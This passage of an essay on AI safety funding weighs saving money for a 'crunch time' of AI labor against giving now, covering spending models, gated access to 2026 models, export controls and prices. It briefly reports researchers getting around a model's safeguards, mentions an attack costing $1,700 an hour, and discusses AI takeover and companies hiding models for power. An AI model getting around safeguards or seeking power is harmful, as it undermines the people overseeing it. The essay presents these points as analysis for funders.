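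Mowshowitz's objection leaves out crunch time itself, which must last at least six months for Cotra's plan to work. Money spent during a period that long comes neither too early nor too late, though Mowshowitz would be mostly right if it lasted only a few weeks. The objection is also stronger against saving 95% than against keeping a smaller reserve, since a donor with an uncertain forecast would want some money for each possibility.

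Carol N, who wrote Manifund's post, attributed the disagreement to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could be anything from mediocre to wonderful, and that steering toward the best futures matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has less reason to worry about waiting, and may see more clearly how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion has begun. Forethought's October episode is consistent with this explanation because it covers problems beyond AI takeover and ways to spend money after superintelligence arrives.

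So part of MacAskill's reserve isn't meant for safety research. Somebody who mainly wants to prevent a takeover has less reason to hold back 95%, because money left over after crunch time would do little to prevent one. Manifund also dislikes MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could eventually hand a foundation to "some aligned AI". If alignment is still unsolved, giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve it seems to Manifund like letting AI take over.

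In 2021 Michael Dickens modeled a single fund that could pay for safety research or keep investing until AGI arrived. With an even chance of AGI by about 2050, the best plan was to invest everything at first and later spend about 3% of the fund a year. Even when AGI was likely within a decade, the best rate never exceeded 5%. But the model assumed that money left over after a safe transition would be valuable. In an earlier version that gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend much faster, sometimes all at once.

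Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model in 2022 and recommended that safety funders spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, with the top rate for a world where AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. Their model could include a "fire alarm", a moment close to crunch time when funders learn that AGI will arrive shortly, and when, and rush to spend what they have left. But a reviewer found that the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether the modelers counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which is clearly an error. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm. Those results are therefore not evidence against a crunch-time reserve, because they left out the spending it would fund. The reviewer also warned that treating all funders as one doesn't work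 when donors respond to each other, which is the situation Manifund describes.

### Room to do both

Stein-Perlman estimates that the pool is some 30 times what safety organizations can use. If so, the dispute matters much less, because donors could spend far more now and still save most of the money. Tripling the nonprofits' spending to $3 billion a year until the end of 2029 would cost about $9 billion. Even with no investment growth, that would use 9% of a $100 billion pool, or 23% of a $40 billion one.

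Applied to the whole pool, MacAskill's 5% comes to more than $1.6 billion a year if the pool is $100 billion, well above what safety nonprofits spend now. If the pool is $40 billion, it would mean cutting current spending by about a third. Manifund's 30–50% of the larger pool would be at least $10 billion a year. Safety nonprofits could not absorb that soon, so much of it would have to go to elections and other causes.

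Stein-Perlman's advice to give more now applies most directly to donors who already have cash. Stein-Perlman would want Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, to give faster even if no Anthropic money were coming. Anthropic's founders and staff can't yet sell most of their shares, so a large part of the pool has to stay in reserve until they can.

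## Will outside funders be able to buy the AI labor when it matters?

A reserve helps only if the donor can buy AI labor with it at the right moment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described two ways this could fail. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself and sell one just good enough to beat their products. Or it might charge more for the best model than any foundation can pay, because it could use the chips that serve customers to train a stronger model instead.

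### Why a company would sell, and why it might stop

Cotra bets that buying AI labor will be fairly easy when crunch time begins. She expects the leading companies to be about a month apart, or so specialized that nobody can say which is ahead, so a company that held back its best model would lose customers to one that didn't. Investors would also push companies to keep selling because they want revenue. A chief executive who gave up sales to build a superintelligence in secret would be acting against investors' wishes, and would have difficulty reassuring them by explaining the plan.

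The market in November 2026 looked much like this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the company's newest public model with its rivals. Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about four points on one coding test but loses to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by two and a half points on a test of business workflows.

Accelerating growth would weaken the pressure to sell. If two companies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, but if that rate rises over time, whichever started first pulls further ahead, even when the other follows the same path. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured, a company with a one-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 20% longer than its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to ten days, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. A leader that far ahead would give up some profit by operating in secret, but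 might end up with power rivaling a state's. Cotra is therefore very unsure how access would change as crunch time went on.

### What the companies held back in 2026

*Gated access* is a developer's choice to keep a model internal or offer it only to selected users. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gated models in 2026, usually citing the risk of misuse. Cotra's argument about competition doesn't cover that reason.

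Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at the start of April but offered it only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. There were nearly 50 at first, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) without selling the model, and it announced no plans to sell this one.

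It lasted about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic expected to redirect requests in less than 5% of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

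Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the same division continues. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one underlying model, but only vetted security and life-science organizations can use it under the Mythos name. On a test of scientific research, Fable, the public version, scores 74.6% and Mythos scores 75.3%, so the safeguards probably hinder most alignment researchers very little. They matter much more for finding software flaws and for defenses against engineered diseases, which were both on Cotra's list of things to buy. Grantees who do that work would have to apply for verification, preferably before they need the restricted version.

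Google's restrictions were shorter. It released Gemini 4 Argon to selected security teams around October 1 (Kovacs 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*) and to everyone else on October 13. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped the AI rankings in late October while only selected security teams could use it (Constantin 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google opened it to paying developers, businesses and some subscribers on November 10.

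Few AI safety nonprofits could have joined the early group. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) says that Google's program is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Members pass a background check, log their use, and may not share access outside their security teams.

| Case in 2026 | What an ordinary customer faced | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
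| Claude Mythos Preview | No sale; a model of the same class after about two months | Refusal |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | About two weeks' wait for each | Delay |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.2 | Weaker answers to some security and biology requests | Restriction on use |
| Claude Fable 5, June 12 to July 1 | No access | Government order |
| Anthropic's internal research models | No sale while they produced major results | Refusal, perhaps temporary |

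In a six-month crunch time, a two-week delay would use up about 8% of the window and a two-month refusal a third of it.

Besides Cotra's two obstacles, a government could block the sale. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including customers it wanted to serve who were willing to pay. The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". Since the government acted this quickly over a disputed security flaw, it might well restrict access during an intelligence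 explosion.

The internal models are the closest thing to the secrecy Cotra feared. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. On December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to a decades-old mathematics problem, also found by an internal model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is holding such models back or hasn't finished preparing them for sale. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams got the output of a model they could not buy, and a safety funder could try to do the same by asking a company to run chosen problems on its internal model and hand over the answers.

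### How high could the price go?

So far, Anthropic's prices have fallen. Verdict reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Google planned to raise its prices. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) gives starting prices of $2 and $10, which were to double on December 1 but would still be half of Fable 5.2's.

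None of this tests Cotra's fear about what happens when a company's own research becomes the most valuable use of its chips. Chip supply is already tight. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory-chip capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). A donor who waited to buy would be competing for whatever others hadn't reserved.

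A large reserve could still buy a lot of some kinds of work after a steep price rise. In Anthropic's August trial, inference cost $4 an hour per agent. At that price, $1 billion would keep about 57,000 copies running nonstop for six months, or about 570 if the price rose a hundredfold. But the attack on HAWK cost about $1,700 an hour, so even without a price rise, $1 billion would fund fewer than 140 such efforts running at once for six months.

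### What a donor can arrange in advance

Cotra's simplest hedge is to own shares that rise when compute gets more expensive, such as Nvidia's. If the price of compute and the value of the shares both rise tenfold, the reserve buys as much as before. But the two are only loosely linked, because share prices depend on profits expected over many years, while chip rental prices depend on current demand. Shares also don't help a donor who is refused access to the labor. Most of the expected money is in Anthropic shares, and an order like the one in June could cut their value on the same day that it stopped Anthropic from selling its model.

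In Cotra's more extreme version, the donor owns chips, rents them to businesses in ordinary times, and takes them back for crunch time. This protects against both high prices and shortages. The chips still need a model to run, and Cotra acknowledged that a funder might have to make a deal to get the latest one. Developers already let their models run on other companies' hardware. Customers can use Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example. But those are huge companies with long experience of guarding data, and a foundation that owns chips would find it much harder to persuade Anthropic to send it a copy. The foundation might do better to reserve capacity in one of those companies' clouds. If every deal fell through, the chips could still run safety experiments.

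They could also run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and no developer can take back afterwards. Such models can be very cheap to run. Willison, who tests new models on a personal blog, described a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on a general index of AI ability at about 3 cents a task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters more as progress speeds up. In a six-month crunch time, a donor who relied on them might spend most of it using models no better than those on sale before it began.

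Open-weight models would be enough for some work. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon researchers' test. Open-weight models may soon handle the well-measured alignment problems of the August trial too, since Claude Opus 4.8 could do those and is no longer among the strongest models. They offer much less protection if only the newest models can solve the hardest safety problems.

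The remaining hedge is to reach an agreement with a developer before crunch time. Some evaluators have gained inside access to developers without paying for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which can publish independently but must accept redactions and possible delays.

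These agreements let people inspect a company, but a donor also wants thousands of AI workers. Anthropic's promise to the US government after the June standoff is closer to what a donor would need. It includes early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The government could demand a lot because it had just taken the company's best products off the market. A foundation doesn't have that power, but it can offer money, trusted researchers and a list of well-specified problems.

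Anthropic's verification programs for security and life sciences don't cover AI safety research as such, but they would be an obvious template for an agreement that does. The agreement would have to state how far the outsiders' model may lag behind the internal one and how much compute comes with it. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving outsiders very little access to an old model. Even with an agreement, outsiders could lose access, since no contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June.

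### Leaving the work to the companies

A donor could avoid all these obstacles by leaving safety research to the companies, which have the best models first and don't have to buy them. Cotra worried that the companies would use too little of their AI labor for safety. If only 100 of a company's 100,000 AI workers were on safety, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would add 900 workers running on the company's best model, without the donor buying any compute. Persuading companies to commit to such an increase could therefore be a better use of money than a large purchase of AI labor.

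Cotra thought a company might prefer to use its AI labor to build up a secret lead, and the power that comes with it, or to make the products that people most want to pay for. Few customers are asking for alignment research. Wiblin suggested that the companies could sign a contract to devote half their compute to safety, so that none of them fell behind the others. Cotra expected this to conflict with antitrust law. A legal requirement would also be difficult, because regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing, which takes more technical expertise than they have.

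Cotra would start by having companies report how much of their human labor, AI inference and model training goes to safety and how much to capabilities. Companies would raise the safety share steadily as their models improve. A company that had done this for years wouldn't need to redirect most of its workforce in the middle of a race.

Some safety researchers also want early access to new models for safety work inside or outside the companies. In one version, a developer would spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to build the next one. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, as Wehner's forecast suggests, a head start would help safety research make up some of the lost time. It would also let researchers study a model before it has helped to build its successor. But the developer would lose a month in a race where rivals may be only a month behind.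 Google's two-week head starts for security teams were a much smaller sacrifice, because they delayed sales without necessarily delaying Google's own research. Giving outside safety researchers the same head start would be a small change to that practice.

### Whether funders could spend in time

Even with a willing seller, a foundation would have to approve spending quickly. The $10 billion that Wiblin was afraid of wasting comes to about $55 million a day if spent over six months. At that pace, everything that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away in 2025 would last about two and a half days, and each of those grants needed several layers of approval.

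Open Philanthropy's staff have moved quickly before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people were at risk of losing grants that its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. At that speed, Cotra couldn't look closely at any of them. For a later program on tests of AI agents, Cotra worked out in detail what a good proposal would look like before inviting proposals, and made $25 million in grants. A funder preparing for crunch time could do that slow part now and decide which problems it would buy AI labor to work on.

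The fear of a false alarm is more reasonable for purchases that are hard to reverse. A donor who buys inference as needed can stop at any time. If a $10 billion program were spread evenly over about six months, two weeks of it would cost about $770 million, a painful mistake that would still leave more than 90% of the money. Chips and prepaid capacity are harder to undo, and donors have to buy these hedges before the alarm.

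Cotra thought the decision would be easiest if AI had already taken over much of the foundation's own work. The AI team might then have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45, and would know from experience how useful AI labor was. Since that may not happen in time, Cotra suggested keeping separate accounts for grants that pay for AI, so that staff notice how large their share has become. If tests of grantees' work showed that AI was especially good at mathematics, the foundation could immediately move money toward mathematical safety research.
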